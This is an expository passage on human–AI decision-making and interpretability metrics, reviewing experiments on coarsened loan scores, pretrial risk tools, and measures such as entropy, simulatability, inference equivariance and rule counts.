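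One common departure from ideal reasoning is to raise the score's likelihood ratio to a power α before combining it with the impression. The power α is 1 for an ideal reasoner, below 1 for someone who underweights the score, and above 1 for someone who overweights it.

Suppose a specialist approves any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. From their impression of an applicant, they put that chance at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. A good score has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an excellent score has a ratio of 16. An ideal reasoner would arrive at 63 percent after a good score and 87 percent after an excellent one, and would approve both loans. A specialist with an α of ½ uses the square roots of the ratios, 2 and 4, arrives at 46 and 63 percent, and denies the applicant with the good score. Suppose instead that the bank sends the same message for both scores. If the two scores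 are equally common among such applicants, the specialist's belief is the average, about 55 percent, and they approve both loans.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a general version of this result. They assume that the bank knows the specialist's impression, and that the specialist's belief after a merged message is some average of their beliefs after the separate scores. If those beliefs deviate from Bayes' rule, there is always a two-level message that leads to better decisions than the full score. They also prove, in line with Blackwell's theorem, that the full score is best for a specialist who follows Bayes' rule.

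Merging can also make decisions worse. If the same specialist's impression is 22 percent, they arrive at 53 percent after an excellent score and approve the loan. After the merged message, they arrive at 45 percent and deny both loans, although an ideal reasoner would approve both. The best place to cut the score therefore depends on the specialist's impression, which the bank usually doesn't know.

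### Choosing the threshold

When impressions are unknown, Dreyfuss and Hoong look for the best single threshold. A slight increase in the threshold changes the recommendation for applicants whose scores are just above the old one, which matters only if the specialist follows the message. It also makes "above" stronger evidence for repayment and "below" weaker evidence against it, so some specialists start or stop following the message.

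This change in who follows the message is small if few specialists are close to switching, or if they hardly care whether the threshold is 50 or 52. If those who follow the message also have fairly typical impressions, the best threshold lies close to the point where someone who knew only the score would be indifferent between approving and denying. When the score is an accurate probability of repayment p, a good loan earns G and a bad loan loses L, that point satisfies

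p × G = (1 − p) × L, which gives p = L / (G + L).

The threshold is 50 percent when gains and losses are equal, as in the experiment. If a bad loan cost four times as much as a good loan earned, the threshold would be 80 percent.

The derivation gives roughly the best two-level message, but it doesn't prove that this message beats the full score when impressions are unknown. The message improves some decisions and worsens others, and Dreyfuss and Hoong treat the net effect as an empirical question.

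### The experiment with loan specialists

In October and November 2024, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience made hypothetical decisions about real applications to the lender Home Credit. They saw facts such as the loan size, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or denied one that the borrower had not.

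In one condition the specialists saw only the application, and in another they also saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. The briefing covered the model's training data, its accuracy and the distribution of its scores, but no condition showed how the model calculated a score. Before the trial, Hoong and Dreyfuss (*Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024) had registered the hypothesis that coarser signals at the right thresholds would improve decisions despite the loss of information.

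| What the specialist saw besides the application | Output levels | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 67.8% |
| Estimate from 0 to 100 | up to 101 | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 2 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 2 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 2 | 66.6% |

The share of correct decisions was 4 percentage points higher with the threshold of 50 than with the full score, and 6 points higher than with no score. The advantage over the full score is uncertain. Its standard error is 1.7 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 7.3 points, and adjusting for differences between applications reduces the estimate to 2.9 points. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the threshold of 50, about three seconds less than with the full score.

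Approving every loan would have been right 66 percent of the time. Specialists who saw the full score could have been right 82 percent of the time by following the model exactly and approving every application above 50. The result is compatible with Blackwell's theorem because the specialists gave their own impressions too much weight and so didn't make the best use of the score. The message "above 50" covers every estimate from 51 to 100, so it makes a marginal case look stronger. With this message, specialists tended to follow the model when their own estimate was between about 40 and 90 percent, and they turned down fewer good applicants.

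The thresholds of 30 and 70 are a useful control. The hidden model, wording and number of levels were the same, but neither threshold did better than the full score, so coarsening helped only when the cut was in the right place.

The experiment also favoured deference to the model, because the model's inputs included every fact that the specialists could see on the application. The specialists' judgement added no information, so any message that made them follow the model more often at the 50 percent mark would have raised accuracy. A specialist who had interviewed the applicant might know something missing from the model's inputs, and more deference could then lower accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong were already running further experiments on this case.

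The benefit varied between specialists. Compared with no score, the threshold of 50 raised accuracy by 9.5 points among men and 2.6 points among women, although the two groups did about equally well without help. Compared with the full score, the gains were 4.8 and 1.4 points. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind the others and made up about half that gap with the model's help. Specialists who underweighted algorithmic advice in a separate test gained more from coarsening, as the theory predicts.

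The specialists' preferences poorly predicted which format helped them. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a two-level message and 35 chose no score. Half of those who had done best with a two-level message chose the full score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's earlier decisions to estimate which threshold would suit that person. About 55 percent would keep the threshold of 50, 30 percent would move to 70, and 15 percent would move to 30. They predicted an average gain of 2.5 points. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is a registered trial of such personal thresholds with 200 to 300 specialists, but its registry entry lists no results.

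### Coarse advice in fact-checking and hiring

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that coarse estimates did not improve people's fact-checking any more than exact ones did. About 2,000 people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with or without an estimate from the language model GPT-4o. They were right 68.9 percent of the time without an estimate, 72.3 percent with the exact estimate, and 72.5 percent when the estimate was replaced by the average of one of three bands (24, 57 or 81 percent). The difference between the last two results is not statistically significant.

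Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this from an earlier experiment that measured how often people were right at each value of the estimate. The curve was roughly convex, meaning that accuracy at the average of two estimates was no higher than the average of the accuracies at each. With such a curve, merging estimates cannot help if people's accuracy depends only on the average estimate a message conveys. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this condition can fail when the person and the model use overlapping information, as participants and the model did in the loan experiment.

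The fact-checkers could also search the web, so they had information that the model lacked. When the model's probability was 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time. The wording differed too, since fact-checkers always saw a probability, while loan specialists saw a sentence that began with "yes" or "no". These experiments show that the benefit of coarsening depends on the setting, but they can't show which difference mattered.

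A coarse algorithm can also help by giving no recommendation when people are likely to be right. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) studies algorithms that recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it or make no recommendation. In the paper's online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm alone.

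### An adviser with interests of its own

An adviser may also coarsen a score for its own benefit. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) describes a company that has an accurate score and sends advice to a decision-maker, who can act at once or pay a fixed cost to open a review. The two share the losses from wrong decisions. Because of the fixed cost, the advice affects both whether the decision-maker opens a review and which action they choose. The company therefore designs its messages around the beliefs at which the decision-maker starts or stops reviewing, and merges scores that it has no reason to distinguish.

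A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half of all insurance claims have a 6 percent chance of being fraudulent and the other half have a 94 percent chance. A wrong decision costs $100, which the company and the decision-maker split equally. A review costs the decision-maker $10 and always shows whether the claim is fraudulent.

With the exact score, the decision-maker's expected loss from acting without a review is $3, so a review isn't worth its price. If the company sends the same message for every claim, the chance of fraud is 50 percent and that expected loss rises to $25, so the decision-maker reviews every claim. The company's expected loss falls from $3 to zero, but the total cost per claim rises to $10, compared with $6 under either the exact score or the algorithm alone.

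Nobody in this example misjudges a probability. The example illustrates Yang's result that, even without bias, a person and an algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone. Yang also finds that shifting liability towards the decision-maker reduces the problem. If the decision-maker bore the whole loss in the example, the company would gain nothing by merging the scores.

Publishing the formula could help the decision-maker here, but only if they used it to recalculate the exact score. The benefit would then come from having the exact score, but researchers who compared decisions before and after publication in a trial could mistake it for a benefit of understanding the model.

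### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has coarse outputs and a simple procedure. It uses nine factors covering criminal history and age to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The first two ratings have six levels and the third has two. A fixed formula combines the ratings with local considerations, such as the court's resources and tolerance of risk, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. Anyone who has the rules can trace a recommendation back to its inputs, which is impossible with COMPAS.

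In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the assessment at randomly selected bail hearings and decided without it at the others. The researchers calculated the tool's recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision in both groups. The data cover 943 cases without the assessment and 948 with it.

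The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing the assessment and in 75.5 percent after seeing it. In most disagreements in both groups, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 percent without the assessment and 25.6 percent with it. This suggests that the assessment affected who was given cash bail more than it affected how many were.

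Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake to release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble if released. But nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released unconditionally. Random assignment offers a way around this, because the share of defendants who would have behaved well if released should be the same in both groups. If judges release 60 defendants who behave well per 100 cases in one group and 58 in the other, the second group must have two more unnecessary cash-bail decisions per 100 cases, even though nobody can identify the individuals.

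Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, and the overall rate of mistakes was essentially unchanged. They could calculate only a range of possible error rates for the tool acting alone, because the tool did not set bail for any group of defendants. Even so, the tool alone made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. It too often recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

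This result is not unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people with algorithmic help. The people with help did best in only 16 of them.

The trial cannot isolate the effect of transparency, because the judge received several things at once: new information about risk, ratings with few levels, an explicit recommendation and a procedure that could be followed. If decisions had improved, any of these could have been responsible. The lack of improvement also doesn't prove that none of them had an effect. The risk ratings might have helped the judge while the tool's tendency to recommend cash bail did harm, leaving the overall error rate unchanged.

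### Decision quality as a measure of transparency

The loan experiment shows why good results in an application-grounded test are not evidence of transparency. The specialists could see equally little of the model's internals at every threshold, yet their accuracy ranged from 66.6 to 73.8 percent. If accuracy measured interpretability, the same hidden model would become more interpretable when the bank cut the score at 50 and less interpretable when it cut the score at 70. Coarse outputs can therefore do well or badly on a test of decision quality, depending on where the cut falls and what the user already knows.

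To isolate the effect of transparency, a trial can show the model's internals to only one of two groups, but both groups must get the same level of detail in the output. If people who otherwise see only bands are shown the formula, those who also have the inputs may be able to calculate the full score. Both groups should therefore see the full score, or the formula should produce the bands directly, as a short decision list does. Higher accuracy in the group that saw the internals would then show that seeing them helped with that task. Equal accuracy would not show that the model was opaque, because a judge may understand exactly how a tool reaches its recommendation and still have no reason to change a decision.

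## Does predicting a model's output show that someone understands it?

Good decisions are weak evidence that someone understands a model, so many researchers test simulatability instead, by asking people to predict the model's output. Anyone who can carry out the steps of the re-arrest list can predict its output for any defendant. But people can also predict a model's output without knowing the steps, especially if there are only two possible outputs or if they have seen its outputs for similar cases.

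### Entropy as a measure of explainability

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, define explainability as a kind of predictability. They give each case a user signal u, which represents how a particular user sees it. In their work on offensive tweets, u records whether a tweet contains any of five words that are common in such tweets. The explainability of a model h for this user is

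E(h|u) = C − H(h|u),

where C is a constant and H(h|u) is the conditional entropy of the prediction, or how uncertain the prediction remains for someone who knows u. If the possible predictions for a given u have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, and H(h|u) is the average over all values of u. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Nobody has to predict anything in this test, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the entropy from data. The formula describes a user who knows exactly how often each prediction occurs with each signal.

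During training, the algorithm minimises the average error plus λ × H(h|u), where λ sets the price of unpredictability. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a very high λ maximises explainability at the expense of accuracy. Their analysis of linear regression with one feature shows what such a model looks like. A limit of η on the entropy means that the slope w must satisfy

w² ≤ e^(2η) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the feature that remains for someone who knows u. A stricter limit pushes the slope towards zero, until the model predicts the average for every case. One of their experiments forecasts the highest temperature of a day in Nuuksio, Finland, from the lowest. By this measure, the most explainable forecast would be the same temperature all year.

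For decision trees, they limit the depth instead, because each yes-or-no test adds at most 1 bit to the entropy of the prediction. With a limit of 2 bits, their tree classified 92.9 percent of test tweets correctly. But the tree only sorts tweets into appropriate and inappropriate, so the entropy of its prediction cannot exceed 1 bit at any depth. A secret model made of a thousand deep trees would also stay within the limit if it had the same two outputs. Limiting the depth does make the tree easier to follow, but it does so by restricting the tree's internals, which the entropy of the output does not measure.

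### Ten levels, two levels and a constant

Suppose a company has a secret score with ten equally likely levels, and a user knows nothing that would help predict it. The entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the user guesses the score correctly 10 percent of the time. If the company splits the levels in half and reports only "low" or "high", the entropy falls to 1 bit and the user is right half the time. If it reports "medium" for everyone, the entropy is zero and the user is always right. With C set to 3.32, explainability rises from 0 to 2.32 and then to 3.32, although the company has disclosed nothing about its formula.

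Coarse outputs also score better on this measure when users are better informed. Merging levels never increases the conditional entropy, whatever u contains, and it reduces the entropy unless the user could already tell the merged levels apart.

The measure also responds to transparency. Someone who has the formula and all the inputs can calculate the score, so the entropy is zero even if the score has ten levels. But the entropy is also zero for an uninformed person when the output is constant, so a perfect rating could mean either that the user can follow everything or that there is nothing to predict.

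The error term in training discourages a constant output, because a constant forecasts poorly. Moderate coarsening, as with the three COMPAS labels, may reduce accuracy only slightly, so the error term discourages it less.

### Corrections for guessing

Several corrections are available, and we can test them on three people trying to predict the secret ten-level score. The first knows nothing about it, the second can tell only whether a score is in the lower or upper half, and the third has the formula and can work out every score. If the second person always guesses 3 for the lower half and 8 for the upper half, they are right 20 percent of the time. Once the company reports only which half the score is in, they are always right.

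The simplest correction subtracts the success rate of blind guessing. Another divides by it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) evaluates explanations with a usefulness score that divides by the accuracy of people who receive no explanation. In this example those people know nothing, so their accuracy is the success rate of blind guessing.

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) uses mutual information, the number of bits by which a person's guess reduces uncertainty about the model's output. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the output, so a further correction divides by that entropy. The table gives each measure before and after the company cuts the score from ten levels to two.

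| Measure | Knows nothing | Knows only the half | Can work out every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 10% → 50% | 20% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Remaining entropy, in bits | 3.32 → 1 | 2.32 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Correct predictions minus blind guessing, in points | 0 → 0 | 10 → 50 | 90 → 50 |
| Correct predictions divided by blind guessing | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 2 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 3.32 → 1 |
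| Mutual information divided by output entropy | 0 → 0 | 0.30 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

All four corrections give the first person the same value before and after the cut, and they no longer reward a constant output. Cutting the score doesn't change the other two people's knowledge of the formula either, but no correction gives both of them a stable value. Subtraction overstates the second person's progress and lowers the third's value. The ratio and the mutual information are stable for the second person but make the third look much less knowledgeable, because there is less to predict in a two-level output. Dividing by the output's entropy solves that problem but more than triples the second person's value. For a constant output, it also gives zero divided by zero.

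The second person has improved in one sense, since they can now predict every output. But simulating a coarse model takes less knowledge than simulating a fine one, so a test of simulation cannot treat the two alike.

### Bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann divide the mutual information by the average response time to get an information transfer rate in bits per second. They reason that quick and accurate answers indicate intuitive understanding. In their experiments, people recruited online sorted book descriptions into nine categories and judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A statistical model had classified the same texts. Some participants saw plain text, while others saw three highlighted words that one of two explanation methods had picked as important to the model.

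Without highlights, the rate was 0.156 bits per second for books and 0.020 for reviews, although participants chose the true category for only 62 percent of books, compared with 78 percent of reviews. These rates are hard to compare because the two tasks have different numbers of categories. A review has two possible labels, which carry at most 1 bit, and participants took 8.9 seconds per review, so the rate would have been only 0.11 even if they had matched the model every time. Schmidt and Biessmann suggest that the rate makes comparisons across tasks and models easier, but this limit makes such comparisons misleading. They also advise keeping the task and the model constant when comparing explanation methods, which avoids the problem.

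The participants were trying to give the correct label and did not know that a model existed. They often agreed with it simply because both were right. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore look at how much the rate increases when people see highlights. With COVAR, the better of the two methods, the rate rose by 21 percent for books and 260 percent for reviews.

However, highlights can reveal the model's prediction. COVAR selects words that tend to occur with the category the model has predicted. If it highlights "dull" and "waste" in a review, a reader can guess that the prediction was negative without learning how the model weighs words. Schmidt and Biessmann found a sign of this when they divided the rate at which people agreed with the model by the rate at which they agreed with the true labels. For reviews, this ratio rose from 0.71 without highlights to 1.2 with COVAR, which suggests that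 people followed the model even when it was wrong.

The formal theory of explanations in *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) has the same weakness. It defines an explanation as valid if someone could recover the model's label from it. Explanations may depend on the label, so simply repeating the label is valid. The paper proves that for models with two outputs, valid explanations are also complete, meaning that information unrelated to the explanation cannot predict the label well. Repeating the label is therefore complete too. The proof requires the output to have a minimum entropy, which excludes constant models.

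### Learning from examples

Colin and colleagues prevented such leaks by removing the explanation before the test. Their 1,150 participants learned to predict which of two outputs an image classifier would give. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's output for each, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, some participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the model.

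One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers chose images so that it was wrong half the time and participants who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would do badly. In the third round, participants without heat maps predicted 62.9 percent of its outputs correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for those who had seen the most helpful kind. The ratio of the two, 1.34, is the usefulness score. No kind of heat map significantly helped participants predict the outputs of another classifier, which confused two species of fox.

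The largest possible score depends on how well people predict the model without explanations. In a third task, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families. By the last round, people without heat maps were already right 78.6 percent of the time, so even a perfect explanation would have scored only 1.27. A low score may therefore mean that the model is easy to predict even without explanations. Colin and colleagues chose two-class tasks to keep the mental effort manageable, and suggest converting larger problems into a choice between one class and all others. This would coarsen the output before anyone tested whether people understood the model.

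Among the people who saw no heat maps, accuracy on the leaves rose from 70.1 percent in the first round to 78.6 percent in the third, although they had seen only the model's output for fifteen images. They had learned some patterns in that output, so no correction for guessing removes this kind of success.

Coarse outputs are easier to predict without understanding the model. Suppose a secret formula uses only prior offences to give each person a starting number from 1 to 10, with all ten numbers equally common. It then uses the answers to 129 other questions to move the number up by one, down by one or not at all, each equally often. Scores that would fall off the scale stay at 1 or 10. After seeing some examples, a court clerk works out how prior offences set the starting number but learns nothing else about the formula. The clerk can predict the exact score 40 percent of the time. If the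 company reports only whether the score is above 5, the clerk is right 93 percent of the time, because the other answers can change that result only for people who start at 5 or 6.

Someone who had read the formula but made an occasional slip could also be right 93 percent of the time. The two-level test would rate this person and the clerk equally, though the clerk knows only one of the 130 inputs. A test that uses the full score or concentrates on cases near the cut would distinguish them better. For defendants who start at 5 or 6, the clerk is right only two-thirds of the time. But with enough examples, the clerk might learn the effects of the other answers too, and then no test of output prediction could distinguish them.

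### Predicting models of students and houses

In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared how well people could predict the outputs of interpretable and black-box models. One set of models forecast whether Portuguese pupils would fail their final year of high school, and the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for it. The other set forecast whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, and they recruited 168 people who worked in real estate for that one.

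The study used four types of model display. Two showed interpretable models, a decision tree drawn as a diagram and a linear regression written as a formula with a cut-off. The other two showed a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. One of these included SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction, and the other did not. Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. For each model, they predicted the output for one pupil or house and then, for another case, named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

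On average, people predicted the two kinds of model about equally well (p = 0.296 in both fields). The test statistics imply that in each field, 33 of the 160 people analyzed were right about only one of their two models, split 20 to 13. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points (95 percent interval about −3 to 11), so the results are compatible with no difference or with a fairly large one.

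The averages also combine displays that had different effects. Among the real-estate workers, those shown the black box without SHAP were significantly worse at predicting their model's output than those shown the decision tree. Those shown the black box with SHAP did at least as well as those shown the tree. In education, people did best with the plain black box, although no display differed significantly from the tree.

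Each model had only two possible outputs, so random guesses would be right half the time. Participants could also draw on their work experience. A teacher who sees poor first-year grades may expect a model to predict failure, however the model works. Every display, including the black box's, also showed the overall importance of each feature. More important features had darker shading, so participants could read the most important one off the screen.

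The tree diagram made that second task harder. Of the 76 real-estate workers who saw the tree, 20 correctly chose the house's grade, compared with 75 of the 88 who saw the black box with SHAP. Many who saw the tree instead chose the feature at the top or at the end of a branch. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question confused some people, who looked for the most important feature in the case in front of them. In both fields, participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes.

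Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, much as they can operate a television. The experiment supports this, but it also shows that predicting outputs is a poor test of whether someone understands how a model works. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of visible internals, because the tree, the regression and the forest were different functions that could give different outputs for the same case. Other experiments vary the size of a model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared showing a model's internals with hiding them while keeping its predictions identical.

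### Inference equivariance

In 2025, the same idea became a formal definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same result. On the first route, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. On the second, someone translates the inputs into the user's terms and the user works out the answer. The name for this agreement is inference equivariance. If m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation, the condition is

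τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In the paper's example, a model receives two features of a picture of a digit, which translate as "is a one" and "is red". Its output translates as "is even". For a zero that is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and outputs 1, which means "even". A person told "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even, so reasoning from the translated input gives the same answer as translating the model's output.

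A constant meets the condition trivially, since the user can always give the same answer. A banded score meets it whenever the full score does, because the user can work out the full score and apply the same cut-off points, but a banded score can also meet it when the full score does not. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree and call a model partially interpretable if the routes agree for only some inputs. By that standard, the clerk's rule about prior offences makes the secret formula interpretable for 40 percent of cases when its output has ten levels and 93 percent when it has two.

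A translation can also coarsen the output. If τ turned every score into the word "number", any model would pass. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require each translated term to apply to the same set of objects as the original. This rules out merging scores in translation, but a company can still merge them in the model itself.

They acknowledge that any function is interpretable in principle, as long as some translation and some form of human reasoning match it. They also acknowledge that checking every input is impractical. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which is far too many to check. (The paper compares this number to the atoms in the observable universe, but there are many more atoms than that.) They propose describing the inputs with a few concepts that preserve everything relevant to the output. Ten yes-or-no concepts would need only 1,024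 checks. This makes the test manageable, but it still compares only the answers and not the steps that lead to them.

### Later versions of the definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, write that the ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", because matching answers do not show that a user understands the model's internal behaviour. They add three conditions. The model must be able to discard input information irrelevant to its output, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and it must belong to a class of models the user can reason about. For example, a student who can only reason with linear formulas could not follow a model that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is present.

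The paper rules out constant models by considering only models whose output depends on more than one feature. This restriction also excludes a rule such as "predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences", which is about as transparent as a model can be. It still allows a banded score with 130 inputs. Banding makes the condition on irrelevant information easier to meet, because a summary of the inputs only has to preserve the band.

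The added conditions don't establish that the user has seen anything, either. The 2026 version of inference equivariance requires only that a matching model exists among those the user can reason about. Someone comfortable with linear formulas can't predict the outputs of a secret one without its weights, yet the formula can still qualify as interpretable for that person. The definition may identify models that would be easy to follow if their owners published them, but it doesn't distinguish published formulas from secret ones.

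*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), turns similar conditions into quantities that researchers can calculate. One condition is that the output must not change if the concepts shared with the user stay the same. To check this, the researchers measure how small changes in the input affect the concepts and the output, then calculate what share of the input directions that change the output also change the concepts. A model with a constant output satisfies the condition, but no input direction changes its output, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens anywhere inside a band of a coarse score.

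Another condition restricts the model to a family of functions that the user can handle, such as linear functions. The paper's examples include piecewise-constant functions, whose output is constant within each region. A complicated smooth score is not in this family, but it joins the family once its owner cuts it into bands, provided the regions match the bands. Coarsening could then turn a failure into a pass without revealing any of the calculation. Preventing this would require the family to also limit the work of finding which region an input falls in. Barbiero and colleagues recognise the need for such limits, giving the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which no human could meaningfully process.

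## Do rule counts and other measures of size separate a decision list from a coarse score?

To limit the work of following a model, researchers have to measure something inside it, and they usually choose size. They count the rules or conditions in a decision list, the nonzero weights in a linear model, and the nodes or levels in a decision tree. Training algorithms can minimise such counts directly, as CORELS does by adding a penalty for every rule. Size measures are still common. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, using sparsity and tree size as proxies for interpretability. It adds that nobody can compare interpretability consistently and objectively across different types of model.

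Size is a property of a model's internals. Coarsening COMPAS only adds two cut-off points to the calculation, so counting its parts doesn't make the coarser score look more interpretable, whereas the entropy measure did. But size doesn't depend on who can see the model. A secret three-term formula is the same size as a published one, although only its owner can count the terms.

### A combined score for rule-based models

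Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, combine size with two other quantities:

interpretability = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity.

The analyst chooses the three weights, which add up to 1. Each term normally lies between 0 and 1.

Margot and Luta base their simplicity score on the total number of conditions across all of a model's rules. The re-arrest list has 5, if an age range counts as one condition. A model's score, between 0 and 1, is the smallest total among the models under comparison divided by the model's own total. If the only rival has 20 conditions, the re-arrest list scores 1 and the rival scores 0.25. Adding a model with a single condition lowers these scores to 0.2 and 0.05, although neither model has changed. Margot and Luta accept that the score makes sense only within one set of algorithms.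 They suggest that a survey of the largest rule set people would tolerate could provide a fixed standard.

Stability describes the training algorithm. The analyst trains it on two independent samples and calculates

2 × number of rules in common / total number of rules in both sets.

Two samples almost never produce the same cut-off for a continuous feature such as income, so Margot and Luta first sort the values into bins and treat cut-offs in the same bin as equal. Wider bins make the two rule sets look more alike, so this term can reward coarse descriptions of the inputs.

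Predictivity is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to that of a naive forecast, such as always predicting the most common class. It measures accuracy, which is a reason to trust a model but does not make its rules easier to follow. If predictivity and simplicity are weighted equally, a model that gains 0.3 in predictivity can lose 0.3 in simplicity and keep the same interpretability score. Rounding a rule-based model's numerical forecasts to a few levels would usually lower the score because the forecasts would be less accurate, even though a reader would still have the same rules. The score cannot compare a decision list with a black box unless someone first expresses the black box as rules.

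### Operation counts and people's answers

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a measure that applies to several types of model. It counts the operations a computer performs to produce one prediction. In a decision tree, each branching takes three operations: looking up a feature, checking whether the path ends there, and comparing the feature with a cut-off. In their example, a case that leaves the tree at the fifth level takes 17 operations, and one that leaves at the tenth takes 32. The count therefore measures the work for a particular case, and it can be small even in a large tree.

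The researchers recruited 1,000 people online. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network with three units in its hidden layer. The features were letters with invented numbers, so nobody could use outside knowledge. In the simulation task, participants worked out the model's answer for a given case, using a form that set out the arithmetic for the regression and the network. In the "what if" task, one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer without a form. Every answer was yes or no, and the researchers balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. They analysed the answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and confirmed that they had tried.

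| Model | Correct simulation | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54 percent for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Since all three models had two outputs, the number of output levels cannot explain why people did better with the tree. The researchers had also made the data simple enough for each type of model to classify perfectly, so the differences must come largely from the calculations and the way the forms presented them.

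The evidence for operation counts themselves is weaker. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. But accuracy fell clearly as the count rose among the trees, and not among the regressions or the networks. The counts for the regressions and the networks did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of more operations from that of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations, but they had no other models as large as their biggest networks for comparison.

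### New concepts, length and repetition

Some kinds of size slow readers down more than others. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied three kinds of size in decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. The rules described the preferences of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One version was about meals and the other about medicines.

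The researchers varied length from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. They also varied the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often the features of the case appeared in the rules from two to five times. A concept was a combination of conditions that could recur in the rules. Each kind of complexity was tested separately in each version, making six experiments with 150 recruits each, or 900 in total. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one feature would make a difference. The researchers removed people who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over an answer. This left 367 people, so the results apply to people who were already fairly comfortable with logic.

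Each new concept added about six seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, and each additional line added about one second. Repeated features had no statistically significant effect on time. The evidence is less consistent for length than for concepts. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only in the meal version, but the values in its results table point to the medical version.

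None of the three kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this led participants to take longer on harder tasks rather than make more mistakes. Someone with unlimited time might therefore follow a ten-line list as reliably as a two-line one, but a busy judge might not.

The researchers also varied how they presented the concepts. In half of the experimental conditions they named each concept and defined it separately, and in the other half they spelled it out inside the rules. Naming the concepts made the rules shorter, but people answered 8 to 13 seconds more slowly. Counting the conditions in the rules would therefore have favoured the slower format.

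No single count seems right for every problem either. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used tests with people to guide the choice of model, and the results tended to favour different proxies for interpretability on different data sets.

### One counting instruction or 126 rules

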